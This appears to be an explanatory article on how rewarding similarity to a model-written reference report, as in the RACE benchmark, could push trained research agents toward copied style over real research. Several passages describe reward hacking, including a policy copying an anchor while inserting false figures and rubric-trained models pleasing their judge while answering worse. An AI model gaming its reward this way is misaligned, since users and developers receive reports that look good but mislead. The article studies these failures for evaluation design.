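# Stylistic homogenization from rewarding similarity to a model-written reference report

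## How a research report is scored against a reference report

A deep research agent uses a large language model to answer an open question by searching the web over many steps, reading what it finds and writing a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and xAI offer one. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) gives the average length of 100 reports from each of four systems, ranging from about 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) for Perplexity to about 9,200 for Google's Gemini. OpenAI's reports averaged about 6,900 tokens, with a standard deviation above 4,000.

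A research report can't be checked against an answer key the way a solution to a maths problem can. In *DeepResearch Bench*, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider it almost impossible to establish a standard answer to research questions such as how the world's wealthiest governments invest. One alternative is to score reports by comparing them with a fixed report, called the anchor report, that a strong model wrote for the same question.

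If a developer uses the score to train a model, the model might learn to raise its score by picking up the anchor's style features (its length, section layout, bullet points, tone and hedging phrases) without improving its research quality. Research quality means finding the relevant evidence, stating it correctly, citing it faithfully and reasoning well from it. If so, reports on very different questions should start to look alike. This is stylistic homogenization, a fall in the variety of style features across reports, whether or not their content also converges.

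### Rewards, judges and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a report, and a scorer gives it a number, called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make outputs with high rewards more likely. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, divides the rewards in use into two families. Rule-based rewards check an answer against a known string or measure its overlap with one, which works for short factual questions. For long reports, developers mostly use a judge, a second language model prompted to score or compare reports, usually on written criteria. A reward model is similar, but its developers train it to score new responses using preference data, which records which of two responses was better.

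Many recent projects feed these scores into Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the policy writes several reports, and GRPO rates each one against the others in its group. The rating is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of report $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. *ArenaFlow* (2026), a training method for agents on open-ended tasks, uses this formula, with a tiny constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero.

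Suppose the policy writes three reports and the judge gives them 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 8, and the squared distances from it are 1, 0 and 1. These average to two thirds, so the standard deviation is about 0.82 and the advantages are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. GRPO then makes the token choices of the third report more likely and those of the first less likely, while the second report's advantage of 0 adds nothing to the update. Implementations usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, which is the model before reinforcement learning; *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes one.

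The advantages depend only on how the scores in a group compare with each other. Scores of 70, 80 and 90 would produce the same three advantages, while scores of 8, 8 and 8 would give every report an advantage of zero. The reason the third report got its 9 doesn't affect the calculation either, so training reinforces better evidence and a tidier layout equally if the judge gives them the same number of points.

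### Why compare with another report at all

The simplest scheme would show the judge one report and ask for a score. Du and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and found that models tend to give uniformly high scores, which hides real differences in quality. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) later measured the problem by asking language models to pick out or rank the better reports in sets of two, three or four. The reports in each set answered the same question and were within 10% of each other in length. When the models scored each report by itself, the scores clustered at a few integers, most often 80 and 85. DeepSeek-V3 chose the better of two reports 50.6% of the time when it scored them separately and 80.0% of the time when it saw both together. Averaged over models, direct comparison was ahead by 24.8 points on pairs and 28.4 points on sets of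 four.

Some of that gap may be an artefact, because part of the benchmark's labels come from a comparative scoring method, which may tilt the test towards comparison. Comparison is also sensitive to order, and reordering the reports in the prompt changed accuracy by as much as 7 percentage points. The bunching is still a serious defect in a training reward. If three reports score 80, 80 and 85, their GRPO advantages are about −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41, which don't reflect any real difference between the first two.

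The obvious alternative, human marking, is slow. According to Du and colleagues, even a PhD-level reader needs 30 to 60 minutes to review one report thoroughly. A training run with 1,000 questions and eight reports for each would need 4,000 hours of reading, even at 30 minutes per report. Having experts set the standard once, in advance, takes less time but still a lot. DeepResearch Bench II, a later benchmark that takes its criteria from expert-written articles, needed more than 400 hours of expert review for 132 tasks. A model can write an anchor report for every question at a small fraction of the cost.

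### RACE, step by step

The best-known score of this type is RACE (Reference-based Adaptive Criteria-driven Evaluation), which Du and colleagues introduced as part of DeepResearch Bench. The reference is the anchor report. Specialists with a PhD or long experience proposed the benchmark's 100 research tasks, which cover 22 fields and are half in Chinese and half in English.

Before scoring, a language model removes the citations, links and reference lists from the report, because long or complicated citation formats can interfere with the judging. RACE therefore does not measure whether the sources support the claims. A separate method, FACT, partly checks this without using an anchor report. It extracts statements along with their cited web addresses, fetches each page and has a model judge whether the page supports the statement.

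RACE itself starts from four fixed dimensions:

- comprehensiveness, or whether the report covers the key areas without important gaps;
- insight, or how deeply it analyses causes, impacts and trends;
- instruction-following, or whether it keeps to the topic and answers the question directly;
- readability, which takes in clear structure and fluent language.

The judge first sets a weight for each dimension to suit the task, and RACE averages these weights over several trials. In one example from the prompt, about whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, the weights are 0.35 for insight, 0.30 for comprehensiveness, 0.20 for instruction-following and 0.15 for readability.

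Next, the judge breaks each dimension into criteria specific to the task, again with weights that add up to 1. For a question about remote work and commercial property, one criterion for comprehensiveness is whether the report covers the effects on offices, shops and industrial space, including vacancy rates and rents.

The judge then receives the task, the criteria and both reports in a single prompt. For each criterion, it writes a short comparison of the reports and scores each one from 0 to 10. It has no instruction to reward similarity between them.

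The last step is arithmetic. RACE combines the marks for each report, using the criterion weights and then the dimension weights, into one total per report. The final score is the target's share of the two totals:

$$S = \frac{S_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}} + S_{\text{anchor}}}$$

Under the weights from the charging-station example, a new report that gets 7 for comprehensiveness, 6 for insight, 8 for instruction-following and 8 for readability has a total of 7.0. If the anchor gets 8 on all four, its total is 8.0, and the new report scores 7 / (7 + 8), or about 0.467. Scores in published tables are multiplied by 100, so this one would appear as 46.7.

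A score of 0.5 means that the two reports have equal totals. It doesn't measure how good either report is in absolute terms, since two weak reports with totals of 4 also produce a score of 0.5. The scale is also compressed, so a perfect report with a total of 10 scores only 0.556 against a reference report with a total of 8. For this reason, Du and colleagues advise readers to look at rankings and proportional differences rather than absolute values.

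If the anchor's total were fixed, the formula would have little effect on training. With an anchor total of 8, target totals of 7, 8 and 9 would become scores of 0.467, 0.500 and 0.529. GRPO would turn these into advantages of about −1.25, 0.05 and 1.20, nearly the same as without the anchor. The order of reports in a group would not change. But the judge marks the anchor again beside each new report, so its total can vary, and a target's score can rise because the anchor gets lower marks. The anchor can also affect the target's marks, because the judge sees both reports while marking.

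### Who wrote the anchors, and who judges

Du and colleagues selected the reference reports from those that Google's Deep Research agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced in April 2025. Their judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tested four candidate judges and picked this one, which agreed best with human experts overall and cost about $0.13 per query. When they evaluated Google's agent as a contestant, it scored 48.88, close to the parity one would expect from a system measured against its own work. OpenAI's agent scored 46.98, Perplexity's 42.25 and xAI's Grok 40.24.

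Newer systems have passed the anchors. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with DeepResearch Bench, reports 53.94 for an agent that stores its notes in a file system and runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also uses a second benchmark with a fixed comparison report, DeepConsult, which counts wins, ties and losses against a baseline on 103 mostly business questions. OpenAI's agent is listed there with 100% ties and an average of 5.00, the same result the baseline would get if compared with itself.

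The April 2025 reference reports were still in use in September 2026, when the Meituan LongCat Team evaluated its agent against them on all 100 tasks in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. The team used the official prompt and aggregation code, but the judge was now GPT-5.5 at its medium setting. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) had already used GPT-5.5 for its RACE evaluation in May.

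LongCat-DeepResearch scored 55.25, ahead of OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.6 Sol (54.95), Anthropic's with Claude Opus 5 (53.43) and Google's with Gemini 3.7 Flash (50.21) in the same comparison. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025, because a change of judge can also move a score. But a score of 55.25 means that the report's total was roughly 23% higher than the anchor's, so the anchor's total was at most about 8.1 out of 10. The anchor was originally the work of a leading system, but the judge now rates it the weaker of the two reports. This mainly leaves the benchmark less room to measure further improvement, but in training it would mean giving the policy a reference that it may already surpass.

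### What the human validation covers

Du and colleagues tested how well RACE agrees with human experts. They used reports from four agents on each of 50 Chinese-language tasks, and three experts scored each of the 200 reports. The experts were more than 70 annotators with master's degrees, none of whom handled more than three tasks. The main measure is how often a scoring method and the experts' average score rank the same report higher, across all 300 pairs of reports on the same task.

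| Scoring method | Agreement on pairs |
|---|---|
| RACE in full | 71.33% |
| RACE with the two reports in swapped positions | 69.56% |
| RACE with the same fixed criteria for every task | 68.33% |
| RACE without the anchor report | 66.56% |
| One overall mark from a plain prompt | 58.89% |
| Human experts with one another | 68.44% |

Removing the anchor lowers agreement with the experts by 4.8 percentage points, or about 14 of the 300 pairs, and lowers the average rank correlation with them within a task from 0.59 to 0.51. But most of the improvement over the plain prompt comes from the criteria and weights, which raise agreement from 58.89% to 66.56% without an anchor. Dropping the anchor out of concern for its effect on style would therefore reduce accuracy moderately.

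RACE agrees with experts more often than experts agree with one another, but this is less impressive than it sounds because RACE was compared with the average of three experts, which is steadier than any one of them. The experts also differed a great deal, and Du and colleagues excluded 13 of the 50 tasks from the within-task correlations because the ratings were too inconsistent. They also report a correlation of 0.995 between RACE and human scores, but this compares average scores for just four agents, and the plain prompt reaches 0.989 on the same test.

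The study supports using the score to rank existing systems. Developers built those agents for other purposes, before anyone could train against RACE. Among reports from such agents, a feature that merely accompanies good research can help a judge find the better report. For example, long reports might come from agents that search more, and a judge that favors length would then agree with the experts fairly often. Training against the score breaks this correlation, because a policy can produce the feature without the research. To test RACE as a training target, someone would have to train a policy on it and then ask experts whether the reports had improved as much as the score had. Du and colleagues did not run that experiment, so their 71.33% does not show whether RACE would work as a training target.

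### Who trains on such a score

Published accounts of deep research training describe rewards other than RACE, even where RACE is the final evaluation. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains on rubrics, or checklists of criteria, that evolve during training, and its tests include DeepResearch Bench. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses GRPO with a rubric generator trained on preferences, then evaluates with the official RACE prompts. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the judge receives one criterion at a time and scores the report on it from 0 to 4. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) uses a smaller judge trained for the purpose, because scoring every report on a full rubric with a large model would take dozens of calls per report. *O-Researcher* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) comes closest to RACE, with a judge that scores the same four dimensions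 but receives only the question and the policy's report. The LongCat team uses the benchmark's reference reports only for scoring.

Another group of methods still scores by comparison but uses no outside anchor. *ArenaRL* (2026) rejects isolated scores as unstable and instead compares the policy's own outputs with one another. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) does the same for long-form answers. *ArenaFlow* uses what it calls an anchor to set the first ranking before a knockout tournament, but the policy generates this anchor itself by taking the most probable token at every step. The anchor therefore changes as the policy changes and carries no other model's style.

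None of these projects documents training on a RACE-style comparison with a fixed report by another model, so the effect of such training on deep research remains a prediction. The closest documented cases come from general writing. *Writing-RL* (2025) has a judge compare each response with a high-quality reference response, and the policy earns a positive reward only if it beats the reference. Because judges tend to favour the text that comes first, the method puts the policy's response second to make winning harder. *R2-Write* (2026) also rewards the policy through a pairwise comparison with a high-quality reference, using written rubrics. It adds a second reward for useful reflection and revision in the model's reasoning, but only when the reward for the answer is above zero.

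## Rewarding resemblance and rewarding a better report

A developer with an anchor report for every training question can turn each anchor into a reward in four main ways. A program can measure how much text the new report shares with the anchor. A judge can grade how well the new report agrees with the anchor, or compare the two and decide which is better. Or a model can turn the anchor into a checklist, called an extracted rubric, and a judge can grade the new report against it.

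What the policy learns depends on which report would earn the highest reward. A useful check is to score a word-for-word copy of the anchor. Rewards for shared text or agreement are closeness rewards, which rise as a report becomes more like the anchor, so a copy gets full marks. A comparison of quality is a relative reward, under which a copy only ties with the anchor. A rubric extracted from the anchor gives a copy full or nearly full marks, but many quite different reports can score just as well.

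### Text overlap

The best-known overlap score is BLEU, which Papineni (2002) described for machine translation. Its premise is that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to professional human ones. It counts n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, for *n* from 1 to 4:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

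Here $p_n$ is the share of the report's n-grams that match one in the anchor, where each occurrence in the anchor can match only once. The weights $w_n$ are usually a quarter each. The length of the report is $c$, and the length of the anchor is $r$. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this score as a GRPO reward for general instruction following.

Without the brevity penalty $BP$, a single sentence lifted from the anchor would get full marks, because all of its n-grams match. Papineni's reason for the penalty is that it prevents this sort of cheating. With a 2,000-word anchor, it works out as follows for reports that copy the anchor in part, in full or with other text added:

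| Report | Words | Brevity penalty | Matching n-grams | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the anchor | 500 | 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 |
| First three quarters | 1,500 | 0.72 | 100% | 0.72 |
| Full copy | 2,000 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Full copy plus 500 unmatched words | 2,500 | 1 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Full copy plus 2,000 unmatched words | 4,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |

The score is highest for an exact copy of the anchor and falls if text is removed or added. Even common words such as "the" don't count as matches in the added text, because the copy has already matched every occurrence in the anchor. Shuffling the copy's sections barely lowers the score, since only the few n-grams that run across section breaks are lost. BLEU therefore pulls a policy towards the anchor's wording and length much more than towards its outline.

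Other overlap scores are less strict in some ways. ROUGE measures recall, the share of the anchor's n-grams that appear in the report. Under recall alone, a report that copies the anchor and then adds any amount of text scores the same as an exact copy. BERTScore compares embeddings, numerical representations of words in context, so paraphrases score higher than they do under n-gram matching. An exact copy still gets the maximum score under both.

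Similarity to a reference is a reasonable proxy for quality in translation because the source text determines most of what a good translation must contain. Two good research reports, however, can use different studies and organise them differently. Papineni accepts that even a translation has no single gold standard, and BLEU can use several references at once, crediting an n-gram that appears in any of them. Using reference reports from several models would therefore weaken the pull towards one model's phrasing, but a report would still get no credit for a finding that none of them contains.

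### A judge's grade of agreement

A judge can recognise the same claim in different words, so it scores long reports more sensibly than BLEU does. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) call one version of this method Reference-Likert in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The judge compares the response with a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model and rates it from 1 to 10, and the training code rescales the rating to between 0 and 1.

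Whether this is a closeness reward depends on the prompt, which can be ambiguous. *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) instructs its judge, Qwen3-32B, to rate overall quality "based on how well it compares to the reference response". The prompt mentions accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness, and describes the reference as a high-quality answer to use as a benchmark. A judge could take this to mean that responses should resemble the reference, in which case a copy earns a 10, or that they should be as good as the reference, in which case the prompt doesn't specify what score an equally good response should get.

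If the judge gives 10 to a report that matches the anchor's quality, every better report also gets 10, and a group of such reports produces no GRPO signal. If it gives a matching report 8, better reports can still score up to two points higher. The same prompt can therefore stop a policy at the anchor's level or let it improve further, depending on how the judge scores a match, which the developer may never have checked.

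### A comparison of quality

A relative reward does not have this ceiling at the anchor. Write $q(x)$ for the total marks that a judge gives report $x$, and $a$ for the anchor. A closeness reward satisfies

$$\text{sim}(x, a) \le \text{sim}(a, a)$$

for every report $x$, so nothing can outscore the copy. Under a relative reward, any report with $q(x) > q(a)$ outscores it. The LongCat team's agent did this on DeepResearch Bench with its 55.25, where a copy of the anchor would get about 50.

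Suppose a GRPO group contains a report that deserves 7 out of 10, an exact copy of an anchor that deserves 8, and an original report that deserves 9. Their BLEU scores might be 0.15, 1.00 and 0.15. The advantages would be about −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71, so training would discourage the best report as strongly as the worst. With RACE scores, the advantages would be about −1.25, 0.05 and 1.20.

Under a relative reward, how far a policy goes past the anchor, and in which direction, depends on what raises the judge's marks. If longer reports get higher marks, the reward pushes the policy to exceed the anchor's length. A closeness reward should make reports converge on the anchor's style. With a relative reward, reports may still converge, but on whatever style the judge marks highest, and they may overshoot the anchor on the way.

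Win/loss rewards, such as the one in Writing-RL, are a coarser kind of relative reward because a narrow win earns as much as a clear one. Their signal also fades once the policy usually wins, because the policy learns nothing from a group of reports that all get the same result. In a group of eight independent reports, this happens less than 1% of the time if each has an even chance of beating the anchor, but about 66% of the time if each has a 95% chance.

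### What the RACE formula changes inside a GRPO group

RACE turns the target's total $t$ into a score $S = t/(t+a)$, where $a$ now stands for the anchor's total. If $S$ were a rising straight line in $t$, the GRPO advantages would be the same as for the raw marks. For a fixed $a$, though, its slope is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{a}{(t+a)^2}$$

Because the slope is always positive, the ranking of the reports never changes. The slope shrinks as $t$ grows, so a step from 7 to 8 adds slightly more to the score than a step from 8 to 9. This changes the advantages only a little, even for totals as far apart as 2, 5 and 8. With an anchor total of 8, their advantages are −1.31, 0.19 and 1.12, compared with −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for the raw marks.

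None of this depends on the anchor's style, because the anchor enters the formula only as a single number, which is the same for every report in the group. Any pull towards its style must come through the marks.

The judge may reward resemblance because it compares the two reports before marking them, so the anchor may shape what the judge treats as a complete answer. A report without a section on future outlook, for example, could lose marks because the anchor has one, even if the question didn't call for it. Du and colleagues tested RACE with and without the anchor, but they measured agreement with experts, which doesn't show whether the marks moved towards the anchor's layout.

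The criteria are another possible source. In RACE, the judge writes them from the task alone, so they can't contain the anchor's headings. They can still favor a general style, since the prompt defines readability partly by clear structure and effective presentation of data. The anchors may even share that style, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was originally used to produce both. The criteria would then still reward a policy for that style if the developer removed the anchor. Developers can also reward structure directly. *O-Researcher* gives report quality a weight of 0.6 and tool use and correct formatting 0.2 each.

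The remaining source is noise in the judge's repeated marking of the anchor. When both totals are near 8, a point lost by the anchor raises the score about as much as a point gained by the target. Suppose three reports all deserve 8, but the judge gives the anchor 7.5, 8 and 8.5 in the three comparisons. The scores are 0.516, 0.500 and 0.485, and GRPO stretches these small differences into advantages of about 1.24, −0.03 and −1.21. These advantages push the policy strongly toward the first report, although all three are equally good.

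Marking the anchor each time can also reduce noise, if the judge is sometimes lenient and sometimes strict with both reports. Near equal totals of 8, the score is approximately

$$S \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t - a}{32}$$

If the errors in the two marks have the same variance $s^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the error in $t - a$ has variance $2s^2(1-\rho)$. This is smaller than $s^2$, the variance without the anchor's mark, only when $\rho$ is above one half. Below that, the developer would do better to hold the anchor's total constant or leave it out of the formula.

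Random errors of this kind slow training but don't push it in any one direction. They would affect style only if the anchor's mark depended on the style of the report next to it. A report with the same headings as the anchor might make the anchor's gaps easier to see, which would reward imitation. It might instead make the anchor's format look standard and raise the anchor's mark, which would discourage imitation.

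### An extracted rubric

To make a rubric from an anchor, a model reads it and lists what a good answer should contain. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, a model wrote 7 to 20 items for each question, working from a reference answer. Each item has a weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake, which they call a pitfall. With $c_j = 1$ when a response satisfies item $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

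$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A copy of the anchor should satisfy nearly every item in a rubric drawn from it, though it could fail one that the model added from its own knowledge. But any report that satisfies all the items earns the maximum reward, whatever its length, order or tone. Style can still affect the reward if the rubric has items about it, and Gunjal and colleagues list style among the qualities that a rubric should cover. Findings beyond those in the anchor earn nothing extra, however good they are.

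Their results favour rubrics over grades for agreement with a reference answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 3,500 health questions and tested it on 1,000 others, scoring its answers with checklists written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on plain 1–10 ratings and 31.7% when the judge giving the ratings also saw a reference answer. Training on model-written rubrics gave 32.0% if the rubrics were written without reference answers and 35.9% if they were written with them, slightly above the 34.8% for human-written rubrics. Reference answers evidently helped under both methods. However, the test also used checklists, which may favour a model trained that way, and it did not measure whether the model's style had changed.

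All three rubric results came from what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, in which the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall rating instead of checking each item and adding up the weights. A judge giving an overall rating can reward a polished layout. *DR Tulu* reduces this risk by giving its judge one criterion at a time and instructing it to judge only that aspect.

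Even with separate items, a policy can learn to mention each one without using it well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares a medical model trained on rubrics with its starting policy. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers, the trained model gained 5.5 points for coverage but lost 28.1 on criteria written by physicians. When the grader was Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss was 8.2. Doubao-lite accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on 27.5% of the physicians' positive criteria before training and on 44% to 46% after, so part of the apparent improvement consisted of answers that only Doubao-lite accepted.

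### Three test cases

Suppose a 500-word report cites stronger studies than the 2,000-word anchor. Its BLEU score can't exceed 0.05, even if every phrase matches. A judge grading agreement can ignore differences in wording, but may still count the better evidence against the report. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found this in an evaluation of answers to Korean legal questions. The judge agreed with human evaluators 88.3% of the time, but it tended to mark down answers that gave more specific details than a concise official answer.

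Under RACE, the result depends on the weights. With the weights from the charging-station example, a short report that scores 9 for insight, 8 for instruction-following and 9 for readability needs about 6.3 for comprehensiveness to match an anchor with a total of 8. That is achievable, but a judge that equates coverage with length might score the report lower.

An extracted rubric gives credit only where the short report overlaps with the anchor's content. For example, a rubric with four essential items, three important, two optional and one pitfall has a total weight of 7.6. A report that covers the essentials and avoids the pitfall scores 4.9 / 7.6, or 0.64. The quality of its studies affects the score only if an item mentions it.

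A long report can score well on BLEU by copying the anchor's layout and most of its wording while inventing evidence. Suppose a policy copies the 2,000-word anchor but replaces every twentieth word with a false figure. It keeps 95% of the single words, 90% of the two-word runs, 85% of the three-word runs and 80% of the four-word runs, for a BLEU score of about 0.87. The same problem affects F1, which combines precision and recall and is a common reward for agents that answer short questions. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) warns that F1 can give misleadingly high scores to wrong answers that share many words with the right one. In its experiments, rewards from a small, cheap language model worked much better.

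An agreement grade does better here because the judge can compare the report's figures with the anchor's, but it can't check claims that the anchor doesn't cover. RACE has the same limit. It also removes citations before judging, so an invented study can look like a real one and perhaps even earn marks for insight. A rubric item catches a false vacancy rate if it includes the correct rate, but not if it only requires the report to give a rate.

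In FACT, the separate citation check, the two agents with the highest RACE scores, Google's and OpenAI's, had citation accuracies of 81.4% and 78.0%. Perplexity's agent scored lower on RACE but reached 90.2%. Google's agent had far more supported citations per report, about 111 against Perplexity's 31, so its RACE lead may partly reflect real research. But nearly a fifth of its cited statements were not supported by the page it cited. The anchors came from the same agent and may well contain the same kind of error.

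A correct report can lose points for contradicting the anchor. Suppose the anchor claims that office vacancies rose in a city where they actually fell. Correcting that one word in a copy of the anchor leaves BLEU at about 0.999, so an overlap score barely changes. A grade of agreement should penalise the correction, because the report now disagrees with the anchor on a main point. With the example rubric, if an essential item repeats the error, the correct report would lose 1.0 / 7.6 of the score, or about 13 percentage points. A judge strictly instructed to check only that item could not restore the points.

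Judges don't always follow the reference, though. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) gave judges reference answers that conflicted with what they knew, and found that they often failed to grade by the reference. The paper treats this as a flaw and looks for ways to make judges stick to the reference. It tested only question answering, but if the same thing happens with reports, it would protect a correct report from being marked down for contradicting a wrong reference whenever the judge knows the truth.

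A relative reward doesn't require agreement with the anchor, so it depends on the judge's knowledge from the start. The judge may lack this knowledge, particularly on recent events, and Liu and colleagues list a limited knowledge base among the weaknesses of language models that judge research reports. The judge may also share the anchor's mistake. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), a judge answered the question itself and then used its answer as the reference. This made it much better at spotting wrong answers when it knew the right one, but when it was confidently wrong, it penalised answers that may have been correct. An anchor from the judge's own model family could have a similar effect if it repeats the judge's error and the judge takes that as confirmation.

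## Why a policy may copy style before it learns research

Every reward described so far gives some credit for better research, so a policy could raise its score by doing better research. The argument for stylistic homogenization is that the policy will learn to copy the anchor's style first, because that is easier. The argument has four premises: the anchor has a style as well as findings, the scorer responds to both, style features are easier to produce and raise the score on every question, and easier gains come first in training. All four are plausible, but each has a serious objection.

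### The premises and their weak points

An anchor report on office vacancies contains figures and studies, but it also has a certain length, a set of headings and a way of qualifying its claims. A score for the whole text can depend on any of these. But style and research are hard to separate completely. If the anchor has sections on rents, vacancies and shops, a policy that copies those sections needs evidence to fill them, so its coverage may improve. The claim that a policy copies style before it learns research is most likely to hold for features that fit any topic and need no new evidence, such as a closing section on future outlook.

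RACE deliberately rewards some style, since readability is one of its four dimensions. But the other three have 85% of the weight in the charging-station example, so research should be the better way to gain points. That holds only if the judge can distinguish good research from text that merely sounds like it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, describe a scorer that failed at a similar task. They trained an emotional-support chatbot partly with a reward model that classified replies as human- or machine-written. One version received the reply without the conversation and was correct on 90.8% of test cases. The policy trained against it learned natural-sounding wording but neglected logical consistency. A RACE judge receives much more, including the question and the full report. But it doesn't open the sources, so a well-phrased false claim can pass unless the judge can already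 recognize it as false.

Once a policy learns to add a closing summary, it can do so on any question with about the same effort. A particular study is useful for only a few questions, and using it requires running the right search, opening the right page and reading it correctly. Some good research habits also help on most questions, such as checking a second source or opening the original study instead of a news article. But they affect the score less directly than stylistic choices such as a bulleted list, which changes the report every time. A second search changes the report only if the policy finds something useful and uses it.

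Another objection is that policies may already write tidy, well-organised reports before reinforcement learning begins, so they would have little to gain from improving their style. Even if a policy does learn style first because it is easier, it may still learn research afterwards. Once nearly every report has a closing summary, including one no longer sets a report apart, and the remaining differences in reward come from something else.

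### A toy model

Suppose each report either has a feature or lacks it, independently of other features. The feature appears with probability $p$ and adds $w$ to the reward. Its log-odds are $\theta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which training can raise or lower. The expected reward from the feature is $wp$, and its slope gives the initial push on the log-odds:

$$\frac{d(wp)}{d\theta} = w\,p(1-p)$$

The numbers below are only illustrative.

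| Feature | Reward $w$ | Current frequency $p$ | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing summary | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0125 |
| A particular finding | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.0039 |

The finding is worth four times as much as the summary, but the summary gets about three times the push because training can only reinforce what the policy writes, and the policy rarely writes the finding. The finding would get the larger push if it already appeared in more than about 6.7% of the policy's reports, if it were worth more than about 0.64, or if the summary already appeared in more than about 91% of reports.

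The same equation shows how large the delay can be. When the summary has risen from 50% to 75% of reports, the finding has risen only from 2% to about 3%. When the summary reaches 90%, the finding is at about 30%. The finding overtakes the summary when both are at about 93%. A developer who stops training early would therefore get mostly style, and would need to train for longer to get the research as well.

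GRPO can increase style's early lead. In a group of eight reports, there is an 85% chance that none contains the finding. If four of them have the summary and nothing else differs, those four get an advantage of 1 and the others get −1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so these values would be the same if the summary were worth ten times as much. When one report does contain the finding, its advantage is about 2.5, but this happens rarely. On average, GRPO raises the initial push toward the summary from about 3 times the push toward the finding to about 9 times. Real reports also differ in many other ways, and judges are noisy, so the effect would probably be smaller.

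A penalty for drifting from the starting policy changes where training ends. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, use the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty:

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r(x)$ is the reward for report $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. In the toy model, this adds $w/\beta$ to the log-odds of each feature, regardless of how common it was at the start. With $\beta = 0.05$, the summary ends at 73% and the finding at 53%. With $\beta = 0.1$, they end at 62% and 13%. The finding gets the larger shift in log-odds in both cases because it is more valuable, but it starts out rare and stays fairly rare under the stronger penalty.

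The toy model favors research by giving the finding as many updates as the summary. In real training, the summary is updated on every question, but the finding only on the few where it is relevant. A general research habit would be a better comparison than a single finding, but it is hard to guess how often the habit would apply and how much it would raise the judge's score.

### Copied style without copied knowledge

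Developers ran into a similar problem in 2023, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example texts token by token. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used it to train models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT answers collected mostly from public websites. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's own, and rated around 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

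On tests of factual knowledge, coding and general academic knowledge, however, training on these broad conversations did not improve accuracy over the original models and sometimes reduced it. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explained how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another. Both answers had an overview paragraph, a list of differences and a closing summary, but ChatGPT's explanation was mostly correct and the imitation model's was entirely wrong. GPT-4's ratings of the imitation models followed the same trend as the crowd workers' ratings, so using a language model as the judge did not expose the problem.

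Imitation can transfer more than style if the examples closely match the skill in question. In the same study, Gudibande and colleagues also trained models on ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 short factual questions, which were generated to resemble those in one of the tests. Accuracy on that test improved a lot and came close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the failure of broad imitation to a gap in knowledge and ability that a modest amount of extra data could not close.

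A deep research policy can look up facts, so it doesn't need to store them all. It needs to learn how to search and how to judge what it finds, but a finished reference report shows little of either. For example, two reports can contain the same vacancy rate even if one policy checked three sources and the other copied the first result.

What a policy copies also depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on the exact words of the reference, including phrases it would never have written. Under GRPO, the policy normally trains only on its own reports and their scores, so it can't learn an unusual phrase from the reference unless it happens to write that phrase itself. A policy trained with reinforcement learning should therefore pick up common features, such as bullet points, much more readily than a distinctive voice.

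### Judges that favour their own model's writing

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote RACE's anchors and was also its first judge, which matters if judges favour their own writing. There is some evidence that they do. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the judgments of language models with those of human raters. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 showed no such preference, and Zheng and colleagues considered their data too limited to establish a bias.

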